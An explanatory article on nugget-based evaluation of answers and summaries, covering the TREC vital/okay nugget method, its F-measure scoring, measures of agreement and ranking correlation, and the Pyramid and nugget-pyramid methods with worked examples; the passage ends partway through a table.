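# Nugget-based evaluation of generated text: splitting answers, summaries and dialogues into weighted units

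## What a nugget is and how nuggets become a score

Nugget-based evaluation is a family of methods that judge a text by the separate pieces of information it conveys. Evaluators list the pieces, called nuggets, that a good text on a question should contain, check which of them a particular text contains, and turn the result into a score. The approach began in 2003 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests for search and question-answering systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) traces its spread to summarization, conversational search and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer.

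### Why wording and overall marks fall short

Suppose someone asks why a city has closed its Mill Bridge. One answer reads: "An inspection turned up fractures in the girders. Repairs should end by October, and until then drivers can take Ferry Road." Another reads: "Engineers found cracks in the supports and warned that the deck could collapse under heavy trucks." Both give the same cause, but the only words they share are "in", "the" and "and", so a program that counts matching words would treat them as unrelated. *NuggetIndex* (2026), a paper on retrieving small facts, describes nugget scoring as more robust than string matching because it credits the same meaning in different words. Word matching would also fail to show that the first answer leaves out the danger of collapse.

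An alternative to nuggets is to have a person read and mark each answer. The NIST pilot that introduced nuggets began this way, as Voorhees reports in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. Two assessors per question marked the content and the organization of each response from 0 to 10. The final marks varied between assessors, largely because they understood "organization" differently; they also had different default marks for responses with a single entry.

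Even from a fair score of 6 out of 10, the builder of a system can't tell what to add. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint about public "arenas", where users see two answers side by side and vote for the better one. It calls such votes "neither explanatory nor diagnostic". With a list of nuggets, two people who disagree about a score can at least find the item they disagree about, an advantage that Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls being auditable.

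### Four steps from units to a score

All versions of the method go through the same four steps, and differ mainly in who or what carries them out.

Nugget-based evaluation starts with creating the nuggets. Voorhees defined a nugget as "a fact for which the assessor could make a binary decision" about whether the response contains it, so each nugget must be small enough for a yes-or-no judgment. "The bridge is unsafe and will reopen in October" is too big because a response can convey only half of it. Evaluators may take nuggets from source documents, human-written model answers or the responses under test. Voorhees's assessors used all the responses plus a definition by the question's author. Nuggets can also be written as questions. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) pair each question with its acceptable answers, so "305 feet" and "93 meters" both satisfy one nugget about the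 height of the Statue of Liberty instead of counting as two facts.

Each nugget then gets a weight. The simplest scheme divides nuggets into vital ones, which a good answer must contain, and okay ones, which are welcome but not required. Other schemes use numbers, such as how many human summaries contain the nugget. Dietz adds a category of things to avoid, such as errors, which lower the score of any answer that contains them. The weighted nuggets for a question form its answer key.

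In the third step, nugget matching, a human or machine judge reads a text and decides which nuggets in the key it conveys. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Great Nugget Recall* that a nugget can match an answer that shares no words with it, so matching takes understanding and some inference. For example, a judge may have to decide whether "fractures in the girders" means the same as "cracks in the supports", which it probably does. Many schemes also let the judge mark a nugget as partially supported.

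Last comes the arithmetic. The basic score is nugget recall, also called coverage:

nugget recall = total weight of the nuggets the text conveys ÷ total weight of the answer key

If every nugget has the same weight, this is the share of nuggets found. Here is an invented answer key for the Mill Bridge question, with both answers matched against it.

| Nugget | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
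| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors found cracks in the load-bearing structure | 3 | yes | yes |
| The deck could collapse under heavy vehicles | 3 | no | yes |
| Repairs should end by October | 1 | yes | no |
| Drivers can take Ferry Road | 1 | yes | no |
| **Unweighted recall** | | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| **Weighted recall** | | 5/8 = 0.63 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The first answer scores higher without weights but lower with them, so the ranking depends on someone's opinion of how much a detour matters. If the evaluator calls the two heavy nuggets vital and ignores the rest, the gap widens to 0.50 for the first answer and 1.00 for the second. Pradeep and colleagues used a vital-only score as their main measure, with no credit for partial support. A true and useful fact that is missing from the nugget list adds nothing to recall.

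### Recall, precision and F

Recall comes from the evaluation of document search, where it is paired with precision. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* gives the standard definitions. Recall is the proportion of the relevant material that a system retrieves, and precision is the proportion of the retrieved material that is relevant. High recall alone is easy to get because, as Voorhees observed, a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect recall score for every question.

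For nuggets, precision should be the share of a text's pieces of information that appear on the key. This requires counting every piece of information in the text, which assessors found unworkable in a trial before the pilot. Voorhees gives the example of a fragment about the actor Christopher Reeve, who "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could be counted as one fact, two or four.

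Evaluators therefore use a substitute for precision. TREC's original formula penalized length. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a recent test of report-writing systems, replaces precision with sentence support, meaning whether a cited source backs what a sentence says. That scheme therefore measures precision over sentences and recall over nuggets.

To get one number from the two, evaluators use the F-measure, a weighted harmonic mean:

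F = (β² + 1) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

P is precision, R is recall, and β is how many times as much the user cares about recall as about precision. Van Rijsbergen defined β precisely as the ratio P/R at which the user would value the same small gain in recall or precision equally. With β = 1, the formula reduces to 2PR ÷ (P + R), known as F1.

If the first bridge answer, with its unweighted recall of 0.75, has a precision of 0.50, its F1 is 0.60. Setting β = 3 moves the score toward recall, to 0.71. The harmonic mean matters most when precision and recall are far apart. A system with perfect recall and a precision of 0.01 would have an ordinary average of about 0.5, but an F1 of only 0.02. Zhang and Zhang (2016) write in *F-Measure* that F is high only when both precision and recall are high.

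### Do two people agree?

Every step before the arithmetic involves judgment, so researchers have two or more people annotate the same material and measure how far they agree. The raw percentage of identical labels is a poor measure because some agreement happens by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

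Chance plays a smaller but still significant part in agreement on nugget matching. On 36 topics (questions in the test set), the NIST assessors who worked with Pradeep and colleagues labeled about 58% of nugget–answer pairs as not supported, 36% as supported and 7% as partly supported. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on roughly 47% of the pairs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

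kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One annotator labels 30 of the 100 as statements and the other labels 40, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

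Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance disagreement from all annotators' labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. Alpha also handles any number of annotators and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. This weighting suits nuggets because a disagreement between "supported" and "partly supported" is less serious than one between "supported" and "not supported".

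Artstein (2017) says in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that computational linguists mostly accept agreement values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes settle for a little less. But a single overall value can hide poor agreement on part of the data. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a question-answering character's replies on a scale of 1 to 5. Overall alpha was 0.786. It was 0.794 for the character's direct answers but 0.097, close to chance, for its evasive replies, which were about half the data. The overall value was high only because the annotators could tell the two kinds of reply apart. Nugget annotators could likewise agree on what is plainly irrelevant but guess when separating vital nuggets from okay ones. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right, since, as Artstein and Poesio note, two observers can share a prejudice.

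### Do two evaluations rank systems alike?

The other test compares whole evaluations, typically an expensive one by people with a cheap one by machine. Each produces a ranking of the same systems, and Kendall's tau measures how similar the two rankings are. Take every possible pair of systems and count the pairs that both evaluations put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). Leaving ties aside,

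tau = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Three systems make three pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) supports choosing tau on the practical ground that people mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better.

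Tau counts all pairs equally, though, including the easy ones. Suppose a machine evaluation ranks five strong and five weak systems, and gets every pair right except those among the strong five, where it is right half the time. It then has 40 pairs in the correct order and 5 reversed, which gives a tau of 0.78, even though it cannot tell which of the strong systems is best. Li and colleagues list this inflation by weak systems among the known risks of machine evaluation.

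What goes into the ranking also matters. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes two uses of a metric that need different tests, arguing that one system is better than another and arguing that one text is better than another for the same input. A run is one system's answers to all the topics. Run-level agreement compares rankings based on each run's average score. Per-topic agreement compares rankings on each topic separately, usually by computing tau for every topic and averaging the results.

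The two can come apart completely. In this invented case, people and a machine each score systems A, B and C on two topics.

| System | Topic 1: people | Topic 1: machine | Topic 2: people | Topic 2: machine | Average: people | Average: machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

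Averaged over topics, the human and machine scores both rank A first, B second and C third, so run-level tau is 1. Within each topic, the machine scores reverse the human order, so tau is −1. Someone who only wants to know which system to buy could use either evaluation. An engineer trying to find out why A did badly on topic 2 would be misled by the machine scores, which rank A first on that topic.

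Real data often show the same pattern in a milder form, and Li and colleagues offer an explanation. Choosing nuggets is subjective, so any one answer key resembles a sample from a larger population of valid nuggets. The sampling errors tend to cancel out over many topics but remain in the results for a single topic. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that ten topics are enough for good run-level correlations.

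### What people dispute

The oldest argument about nuggets, already present in the bridge example, is over who decides their importance. A single expert can judge it, evaluators can count how many people independently mention a nugget, or a language model can assign the labels, and the choice can change the winner.

A second argument is that an answer key requires a question that doesn't change while someone answers it, but in a conversation the user may add a detail, change the subject or lose patience. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had a version of this problem with their arena data, and left out all multi-turn conversations because a vote on a whole conversation does not reliably reflect what the user thought of each reply.

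Dietz compares a language model grading the output of language models to a fifth-grader grading their own essays, and would have people decide what matters and use the model only to match nuggets to the text. Pradeep and colleagues automated both steps and found strong agreement with human assessors at the run level but much weaker agreement on single topics.

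## One assessor decides what matters: the TREC method

TREC's question-answering test began in 1999 with factoid questions, such as how many calories there are in a Big Mac. An assessor can mark the reply to such a question right or wrong. "Who is Aaron Copland?" is harder to mark. The sample answer in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004) has six items, including that Copland was an American composer, wrote ballets and symphonies, and was a communist. Most replies will contain some of these items and miss others, so the scoring has to allow partial credit.

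### The 2003 pilot

NIST developed its method in a pilot for AQUAINT, a program sponsored by the US Department of Defense for research on harder questions. Voorhees reports that six contractors submitted eight runs, labeled A to H, on 25 questions of the form "Who is…" or "What is…". A response was a list of text fragments, with the most important first and no limit on length. NIST's assessors wrote the questions and a definition of a paragraph or two for each. The question's author and a second assessor judged every response.

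The assessors judged every response twice. In the first round they gave marks out of 10 for content and organization, and these marks depended heavily on the assessor. In the second round each assessor drew up a list of nuggets for the question, decided which ones were vital, and marked where each nugget appeared in each response. Voorhees then computed an F score for every response and averaged the scores over the questions.

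| System | Average length in characters | F, question's author | F, other assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 936 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
| D | 282 | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 | 0.671 |
| E | 534 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| B | 1,237 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 | 0.365 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of D and G, whose scores are almost the same. Their Kendall's tau is 0.93, compared with 0.71 for the two rankings from the first round. The nugget scores also fit the assessors' agreement in the first round that F was best, A was second, and C and H were worst.

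Voorhees concluded that people agree well enough about the basic concepts in a definition to make recall computable. The test was fairly demanding in one respect, since the two assessors wrote separate lists. But the eight systems were easy to rank because there were large gaps between them. Voorhees also did not report how many nuggets the two lists for each question shared, so rather different lists could have produced the agreement in scores.

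Precision could not be measured directly because assessors could not count all the facts in a response. Voorhees instead used text length, a measure borrowed from summary evaluation, reasoning that users would prefer the shorter of two definitions containing the same concepts. The pilot allowed each response 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contained, and lowered the precision score only when the response exceeded this allowance.

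Voorhees called this approximation crude, and the pilot's sample response to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" shows why. Its five fragments convey two of the three vital nuggets and one non-vital nugget, so the allowance is 300 characters. The fragments total only about 170 characters, so precision is a perfect 1, even though one fragment is the meaningless phrase "the name attraction" and another repeats that Reeve was an actor.

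### The procedure at TREC

TREC 2003 added definition questions to its main test as one of three question types, which NIST scored separately and then combined, according to NIST's *Overview* of that year's track. The 50 definition questions came from search logs that Microsoft and AOL donated, according to NIST's *TREC 2003 QA Data*.

From 2004, NIST grouped its questions into series, each about a single target. The series on Franz Kafka covers where and when he was born, his ethnic background and the books he wrote, and ends with an "Other" question. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, paraphrases this last question as a request for interesting things about the target that the user doesn't know enough to ask about directly. A system earns no credit there for naming Kafka's books, because an earlier question covers them. NIST otherwise judged "Other" questions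 as it had judged definition questions.

*Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) describes the judging in detail. NIST pools the answers from all the runs, hides which system each one came from, and gives the whole pool to a single assessor. Using the pool and the research done while writing the question, the assessor lists the nuggets and labels each one vital or okay. The entries are mainly a memory aid. Some are sentences copied from documents and others are telegraphic notes, and how readable they are depends a lot on the assessor.

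The same assessor then reads each run in turn and marks the nuggets that appear in it, judging by meaning rather than wording. Each nugget counts once per run, however often the system repeats it, and one passage can match several nuggets or none.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, reproduce the answer key for AARP, an American organization for older people. It has four vital nuggets:

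- it has more than 30 million members
- it is the largest seniors' organization
- it is the largest dues-paying organization
- people can join from the age of 50

The five okay nuggets include AARP's heavy spending on research and education, its reliance on volunteers, and its income from product endorsements. The endorsement income is listed twice, once as "receives millions for product endorsements" and once as "receives millions from product endorsements".

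Hildebrandt and colleagues, who had entered a system in TREC 2003, found exact duplicates in the keys for three of the 50 questions and near-synonyms in several more. The key for "What is TB?" lists a "highly infectious lung disease", a "contagious respiratory disease" and a "common communicable disease". The keys also omitted facts. Their system had reported that the skier Alberto Tomba is Italian and that simple formulas can describe fractals, but neither fact was on the assessor's list, even as an okay nugget. Their more basic objection was to pooling, which can leave a vital fact out of the key if no system returns it and the assessor's own research misses it.

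### The formula

The score for one answer is the F-measure of the recall and precision below, in which length means the number of non-whitespace characters in the whole answer:

recall R = vital nuggets returned ÷ vital nuggets in the answer key

allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets returned + okay nuggets returned)

precision P = 1 if the length is within the allowance, and otherwise allowance ÷ length

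NIST set β, the weight given to recall, to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in 2004 and 2005, which gives the scores F(5) and F(3). A run's final score is its average F over all questions.

Suppose the answer key has five vital nuggets, and an answer of 400 characters conveys two of them and one okay nugget. Recall is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40. The three nuggets earn an allowance of 300 characters, so precision is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75. With β = 3,

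F = 10 × 0.75 × 0.40 ÷ (9 × 0.75 + 0.40) = 3 ÷ 7.15 ≈ 0.42

If the system fits one more nugget into the same 400 characters, precision rises to 1 whether the nugget is vital or okay. A vital nugget also raises recall to 0.60 and F to 0.63, while an okay nugget leaves recall unchanged and raises F only from 0.420 to 0.426. This is by design, because Voorhees wanted okay nuggets to act as a "don't care" condition, neither rewarded nor punished. They count toward the allowance only so that a system doesn't lose precision by including them.

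The length penalty is weak at these settings. If the system in the example pads its original answer to 4,000 characters without adding a nugget, F(3) falls from 0.42 to 0.28, and F(5) only from 0.41 to 0.34.

Something close to this happened in TREC 2003. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a baseline that BBN submitted for comparison. It took sentences that mentioned the target, skipped those that mostly repeated earlier words, and stopped at about 4,000 characters. The baseline scored 0.49, beating every run except BBN's other three, the best of which scored 0.555. Xu and colleagues thought that either the field was immature or β = 5 had "fooled" the measure into rewarding long answers. Their breakdown favors the second explanation, at least in part, because perfect precision on every question would have raised their best run only to 0.614, while perfect recall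 would have raised it to 0.797.

Hildebrandt and colleagues' system averaged 620 characters per answer, against 2,059 for the winner, and scored 0.309. When they recomputed the scores with β = 1, the gap between the two systems almost vanished and theirs came out well ahead of the baseline. They had an interest in that result, but the arithmetic is correct, and in the pilot the terse system G had also moved from fourth place to first when Voorhees lowered β. Voorhees had called the value of 5 arbitrary from the start. Hildebrandt and colleagues doubted that any correct value exists, since a student writing a term paper wants completeness and someone reading on a handheld device wants brevity.

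### Why one person's judgment might be the right standard

An answer key of this kind records one person's view of what matters about AARP or Aaron Copland. Dang and Lin argue that this is desirable, because a score based on one assessor's labels reflects how well an answer would satisfy an actual person, whereas a score based on pooled opinion models "a mythical average user". If half the people who ask about Copland care about his music and the other half about his politics, averaging their opinions gives every nugget the same middling weight, which matches neither group's view.

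The argument draws on a long tradition in document search research, where a single assessor decides which documents are relevant, even though another assessor is known to decide differently. Dang and Lin contrast this with tasks such as labeling the grammar of sentences. Other programs use most of a grammar parser's output, so researchers write elaborate guidelines until their annotators agree. Search results and answers go to people, who differ on what matters, and a system has to cope with those differences. Evaluators who remove them are testing systems on an easier problem than the real one.

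None of this would help if the choice of assessor determined which system scored best. Dang and Lin cite studies of document search in which judgments of relevance varied widely but the ranking of systems barely changed. Voorhees's small pilot found the same for nuggets. These results support averages over many questions, but they give little assurance about the score for a single question.

NIST's assessors stood in for an average reader of American newspapers who had come across an unfamiliar term, but how well they represented a real user is also debatable. Voorhees acknowledged that NIST staff edited the 2004 question series so heavily that they no longer truly sampled what the assessors had wanted to know. An assessor's judgments can also change. In 2006, one assessor labeled Prince Edward's long courtship a vital fact about his wedding, then labeled it only okay when judging the same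 list again.

The argument against blending people's opinions into one set of weights does not justify using only one assessor. An evaluator could ask ten people for labels, score each answer separately against each person's labels, and average the ten scores, as Dang and Lin themselves propose. Each score would still model a real user, so the remaining reason to stop at one assessor is cost.

### Topics on which half the runs score zero

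The more damaging objection is that an answer can convey every okay nugget and still score zero. Only vital nuggets count toward recall, so an answer without any has a recall of zero and therefore an F of zero. An answer on AARP that covered only its research spending, volunteers and endorsements would get the same score as a blank answer. Hildebrandt and colleagues pointed this out after the first year, arguing that related information can still be useful to someone who didn't get the essentials.

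Lin and Demner-Fushman counted how often the problem could arise. In the table below, a median of zero means that at least half of the runs scored zero on that topic.

| Test | Topics | With one vital nugget | With two vital nuggets | With a median score of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC 2003 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| TREC 2004 | 64 | 2 | 15 | 41 |
| TREC 2005 | 75 | 5 | 16 | 44 |

About a quarter of the topics each year had only one or two vital nuggets. For the 2005 topic on the F16 fighter plane, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. A system that described the plane's makers, speed and weapons but left out that date got zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman write that finding such a nugget is often a matter of luck, and assessor mistakes make the problem worse. Hildebrandt and colleagues submitted the same answers three times in 2003 under different run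 names, and on "Who is Alger Hiss?" one copy scored 0.671 while another scored zero.

But short lists of vital nuggets don't explain all the zeros. In 2004, 41 topics had a median score of zero and only 17 had one or two vital nuggets, so at least half the runs must also have scored zero on at least 24 topics with three or more vital nuggets. Many of the systems were poor. Voorhees's figures for the other question types in 2004 support this, since the median was zero for 92% of the factoid questions and 71% of the list questions, compared with 64% of the Other questions.

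So the count of zero medians overstates the harm that the labels do. But a zero on a factoid question means the system got the answer wrong, while an answer that scores zero on an Other question may still contain several facts the assessor found interesting, and the score doesn't show which answers do. A harsh assessor isn't to blame for the zero medians. When Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine other people relabel the same nuggets, the number of zero medians for 2004 ranged from 29 to 49, depending on whose labels they used.

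Hildebrandt and colleagues doubted that the assessor's strict standard was predictable, though system builders might accept it if it were. For "What is Bausch & Lomb?", the assessor had marked the company's roughly 12,000 employees, its presence in 50 countries and its annual revenue as vital, but its headquarters in Rochester, New York, as only okay. They considered the headquarters more important than the 50 countries, and saw little hope that a program could learn the assessor's distinction.

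The zeros also make it harder to check how reliable the evaluation is. Researchers estimate reliability by splitting the questions into two random halves and counting how often the better of two runs on one half is the worse on the other. Voorhees (2005), in *Using Question Series To Evaluate Question Answering System Effectiveness*, warns that this kind of analysis relies on the variability of the scores, so a mass of zeros makes an evaluation look much more reliable than it probably is. Even without correcting for this, the 2003 definition scores were noisy. Two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was better, and relatively few pairs did.

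To remedy this, Voorhees combined the factoid, list and Other scores within each series and treated the series as the unit. Only four of the 64 series in 2004 then had a median score of zero. With at least 47 series, a difference of 0.05 between two runs kept the error rate at 5% or less, and 70% of the pairs of runs differed by at least that much. This made the overall ranking of systems more trustworthy, but the nugget score made up only a quarter of the combined score for a full series and was still as coarse as before on its own.

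By 2006, NIST's organizers described the split between vital and okay nuggets as a known weakness. Dang, Lin and Kelly (2006), in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, report that NIST asked eight assessors to label every nugget and computed a second score from their combined votes, though the single assessor's labels still determined the official score. Pradeep and colleagues adopted the same two labels from Voorhees when they automated the method for RAG systems in 2025.

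## Importance measured by how many people agree: the Pyramid method

People who summarize the same news articles choose different facts, and one person may choose differently on another day. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, cite evidence of this from as early as 1961. Yet in its first years, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), NIST's annual test of summarization systems, scored each system's summary against a single human summary. In 2003 NIST had four human summaries for each of 30 sets of articles but no criteria for choosing which one to score against.

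*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) examined how the other three human summaries scored against the standard. Some scored as low as 0.1 out of 1, while machine summaries could score as high as 0.5. An earlier analysis of DUC had found that scores depended more on the choice of standard than on the choice of system.

Newer measures have the same problem. *References Matter* (2025) took 100 news articles, each with eleven human summaries, and scored every summary against the other ten with ROUGE-1, a common measure that counts shared words on a scale of 0 to 100. The best and worst human summaries of an article were about 35 points apart on average, while the best and worst systems were less than 20 apart.

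TREC handled such differences by picking one assessor and accepting that person's opinion. Nenkova and Passonneau argued instead that if no single best summary exists, evaluators should collect several and measure a fact's importance by how many writers included it. Nobody has to rate importance separately, because the writers show it by what they choose to include in 100 words.

### From summaries to weighted units

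The method divides summaries into summary content units (SCUs). An SCU is a meaning, no longer than a clause, that appears in one or more of the human summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau define SCUs by a procedure instead of by grammar or logic. Annotators find similar sentences in different summaries, then look within them for smaller parts that mean the same thing.

One example comes from four summaries of articles about the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie, Scotland. Each summary has a sentence about the suspects, and the four sentences share two SCUs.

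| Summary | Words expressing the accusation | Words expressing its date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | "two Libyans indicted" | "in 1991" |
| B | "Two Libyans were indicted" | "in 1991" |
| C | "Two Libyans, accused" | none |
| D | "Two Libyan suspects were indicted" | "in 1991" |
| **Weight** | **4** | **3** |

The weight of an SCU is the number of summaries that express it. The annotators treated "accused" and "indicted" as having the same meaning and labeled it in their own words as "two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing". The sentence in summary D doesn't mention Lockerbie, so they took that part from the context. The rest of the four sentences, including the death toll of 270 in summary C, went into nine other SCUs.

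The list of SCUs keeps growing as writers are added. Four 100-word summaries yield about 34 to 40 SCUs, and ten yield about 60. In an earlier project, van Halteren and Teufel had split 50 summaries of one 600-word article into 256 similar units, called "factoids", and considered it a disadvantage that the inventory depended on which summaries they started with. Nenkova and Passonneau disagreed, arguing that no correct inventory exists because writers have different knowledge and goals. In their view, a set of weighted SCUs represents "an emergent consensus as to the most frequently recognized content".

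SCUs with the same weight form a tier. With four summaries, the top tier holds the SCUs that all four writers included, and the bottom tier holds those that only one included. The top tier is usually small and the bottom tier large, hence the name "pyramid". A summary with ideal content includes every SCU in a tier before including any from the tier below.

This rule allows several equally good summaries. Suppose the top tier has two SCUs and the next has four. An ideal summary of four SCUs contains both from the top tier and any two from the next, so six different combinations get full marks. Under the old DUC method, at most one of them could have matched the standard exactly.

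### The Pyramid score

Nugget recall divides by the weight of the whole answer key. That would be harsh here, since no 100-word summary can hold everything that four writers mentioned between them. The Pyramid score instead compares a summary with the best one possible for the same number of units:

Pyramid score = D ÷ Max

D is the total weight of the SCUs in the summary, and Max is the largest total that the same number of SCUs from the pyramid could have. To find Max for a summary of X units, take whole tiers from the top down until the next tier, with weight j, has enough SCUs to supply the remainder:

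Max = total weight of the tiers above j + j × (X − number of SCUs in those tiers)

For example, suppose a pyramid has two SCUs of weight 4, three of weight 3 and some lighter ones. If a summary expresses four SCUs, with weights of 4, 3, 3 and 1, D is 11. The four heaviest SCUs it could have expressed are both of weight 4 and two of weight 3, so Max is 8 + 3 × (4 − 2) = 14. The score is 11 ÷ 14, or 0.79.

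If this summary adds a fifth fact that none of the writers mentioned, D stays at 11 because the new fact has a weight of zero. Max rises to 17, the total weight of the best five SCUs, so the score drops to 0.65. The score therefore behaves like precision, penalizing a summary for including less important facts. It also has precision's weakness, since a summary consisting of a single SCU of weight 4 gets a perfect 1.

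Nenkova and colleagues later defined a modified score that behaves like recall. It fixes X at the average number of SCUs in the human summaries, whatever the length of the summary being scored. If that average is five, Max is 17 for every summary in this example. The summary with one SCU now scores 4 ÷ 17, or 0.24, and the summary with four SCUs scores 0.65 with or without the irrelevant fact.

The modified score also takes less work. For the original score, annotators have to split up and count everything in the summary that isn't in the pyramid, and many annotators at DUC 2005 were unsure how to do this. TREC's assessors had given up on measuring precision because of much the same difficulty. The modified score also distinguished better between systems at DUC 2005.

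Both versions treat SCUs as independent, which they often aren't. A summary can hardly give the date of the Lockerbie indictment without mentioning the indictment, so one short sentence gets credit for both SCUs, a combined weight of 7. Nenkova and Passonneau thought that the lighter of two related SCUs typically depends on the heavier one. They named this dependence as one of the method's two drawbacks, along with the labor of building a pyramid.

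### How many writers are enough

Each weight is a count from a small sample of writers, so another group might have produced different counts. To see how much this matters, Nenkova and Passonneau had students write six more summaries for each of three sets of articles, giving ten per set. They could then score any one summary against a pyramid built from up to nine others.

The set about a crisis at Philippine Airlines shows what can go wrong. The letters below stand for the four original writers.

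| Pyramid built from | A | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three other original summaries | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| All nine other summaries | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Adding six more writers completely reverses the order. Summary A left out the airline's failed negotiations with Cathay Pacific and the president's role in ending the shutdown. These facts had fairly low weights among the original writers but high weights among all nine. Nenkova and Passonneau treat differences below 0.06 as no difference, so the gaps between neighboring scores in the bottom row don't mean much, but A and J differ by 0.11.

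They then compared pairs of summaries from all three sets, using the nine-summary pyramids as the standard. With a pyramid built from one summary, the comparisons were wrong 35% of the time, counting false differences, missed differences and reversals. The error rate fell to 14% with four summaries and 10% with five. With four or more, a clearly better summary almost never came out as the worse one. They recommended building each pyramid from four or five summaries.

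Teufel and van Halteren had concluded that 20 to 30 reference summaries were necessary. Nenkova and colleagues explain that the two groups set different standards. Teufel and van Halteren wanted the ranking to stay nearly the same whoever wrote the reference summaries, so they counted every change of order, even between summaries with almost equal scores. Five writers are enough to tell a good summary from a clearly worse one, but not to rank six similar ones.

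Adding more writers can't correct for bad ones, because the weighting assumes that all the writers are equally capable and good at summarizing. Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge this assumption.

### Nugget pyramids: several assessors, one list

Lin and Demner-Fushman brought the idea to TREC's question-answering test in 2006 to address the many topics on which at least half the runs scored zero. They couldn't just count how many answers contained a nugget, because TREC's answers came from programs, and a fact's popularity among programs is no evidence that people care about it.

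Nine other people, a mix of graduate students and volunteers from the field, labeled each nugget on the NIST assessor's list vital or okay. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number on that topic so that the top weight is 1. Recall is computed with these weights, and the length-based precision is unchanged.

For the AARP answer key, all ten sets of labels give these weights:

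| Nugget | NIST assessor's label | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest seniors' organization | vital | 1.0 |
| Membership from the age of 50 | vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organization | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | okay | 0.2 |
| Heavy spending on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Millions from product endorsements (listed twice) | okay | 0.1 each |
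| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | okay | 0.0 |

An answer that covers only the volunteers, the research spending and the endorsements now has a recall of 0.5 ÷ 3.9, or 0.13, instead of zero. The pyramid doesn't fix the list itself, so the endorsement income still counts twice.

Using all ten sets of labels reduced the number of topics with a median score of zero from 22 to 17 for TREC 2003, from 41 to 23 for 2004 and from 44 to 27 for 2005. Lin and Demner-Fushman attribute the remaining zeros to the systems. Two assessors were enough to capture most of the variation in people's opinions, but the number of zeros kept falling until there were about five assessors, the number they recommend.

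A nugget pyramid takes much less work to build than a pyramid of SCUs. The assessors made snap judgments from the list, without seeing any documents or answers, and Dang and Lin report that when NIST tried the method in 2006, it took each assessor a couple of hours. But labeling a list doesn't force assessors to leave things out, as writing a 100-word summary does, so they can call every nugget vital. They can also vote only on what the first assessor wrote down, so a fact missing from that list has no weight, however many people would have wanted it. Dang and Lin considered having several assessors draw up separate lists, but someone would then have to align the lists by deciding which nuggets overlap or imply one another.

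### Pooling the votes or averaging the people

Once several people have labeled the same nuggets, there are two ways to combine their opinions. A nugget pyramid pools the votes into one set of weights and scores each answer once. Dang and Lin instead proposed scoring each answer against each person's labels separately and averaging the scores.

They print six nuggets about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward, with nine sets of labels from eight assessors (the primary assessor, who drew up the list, labeled it twice). In the table below, these six are treated as the whole answer key. The last two columns give the recall of a response that conveys only that row's nugget.

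| Nugget | Primary assessor's first label | Vital votes out of 9 | Recall, votes pooled | Recall, people averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
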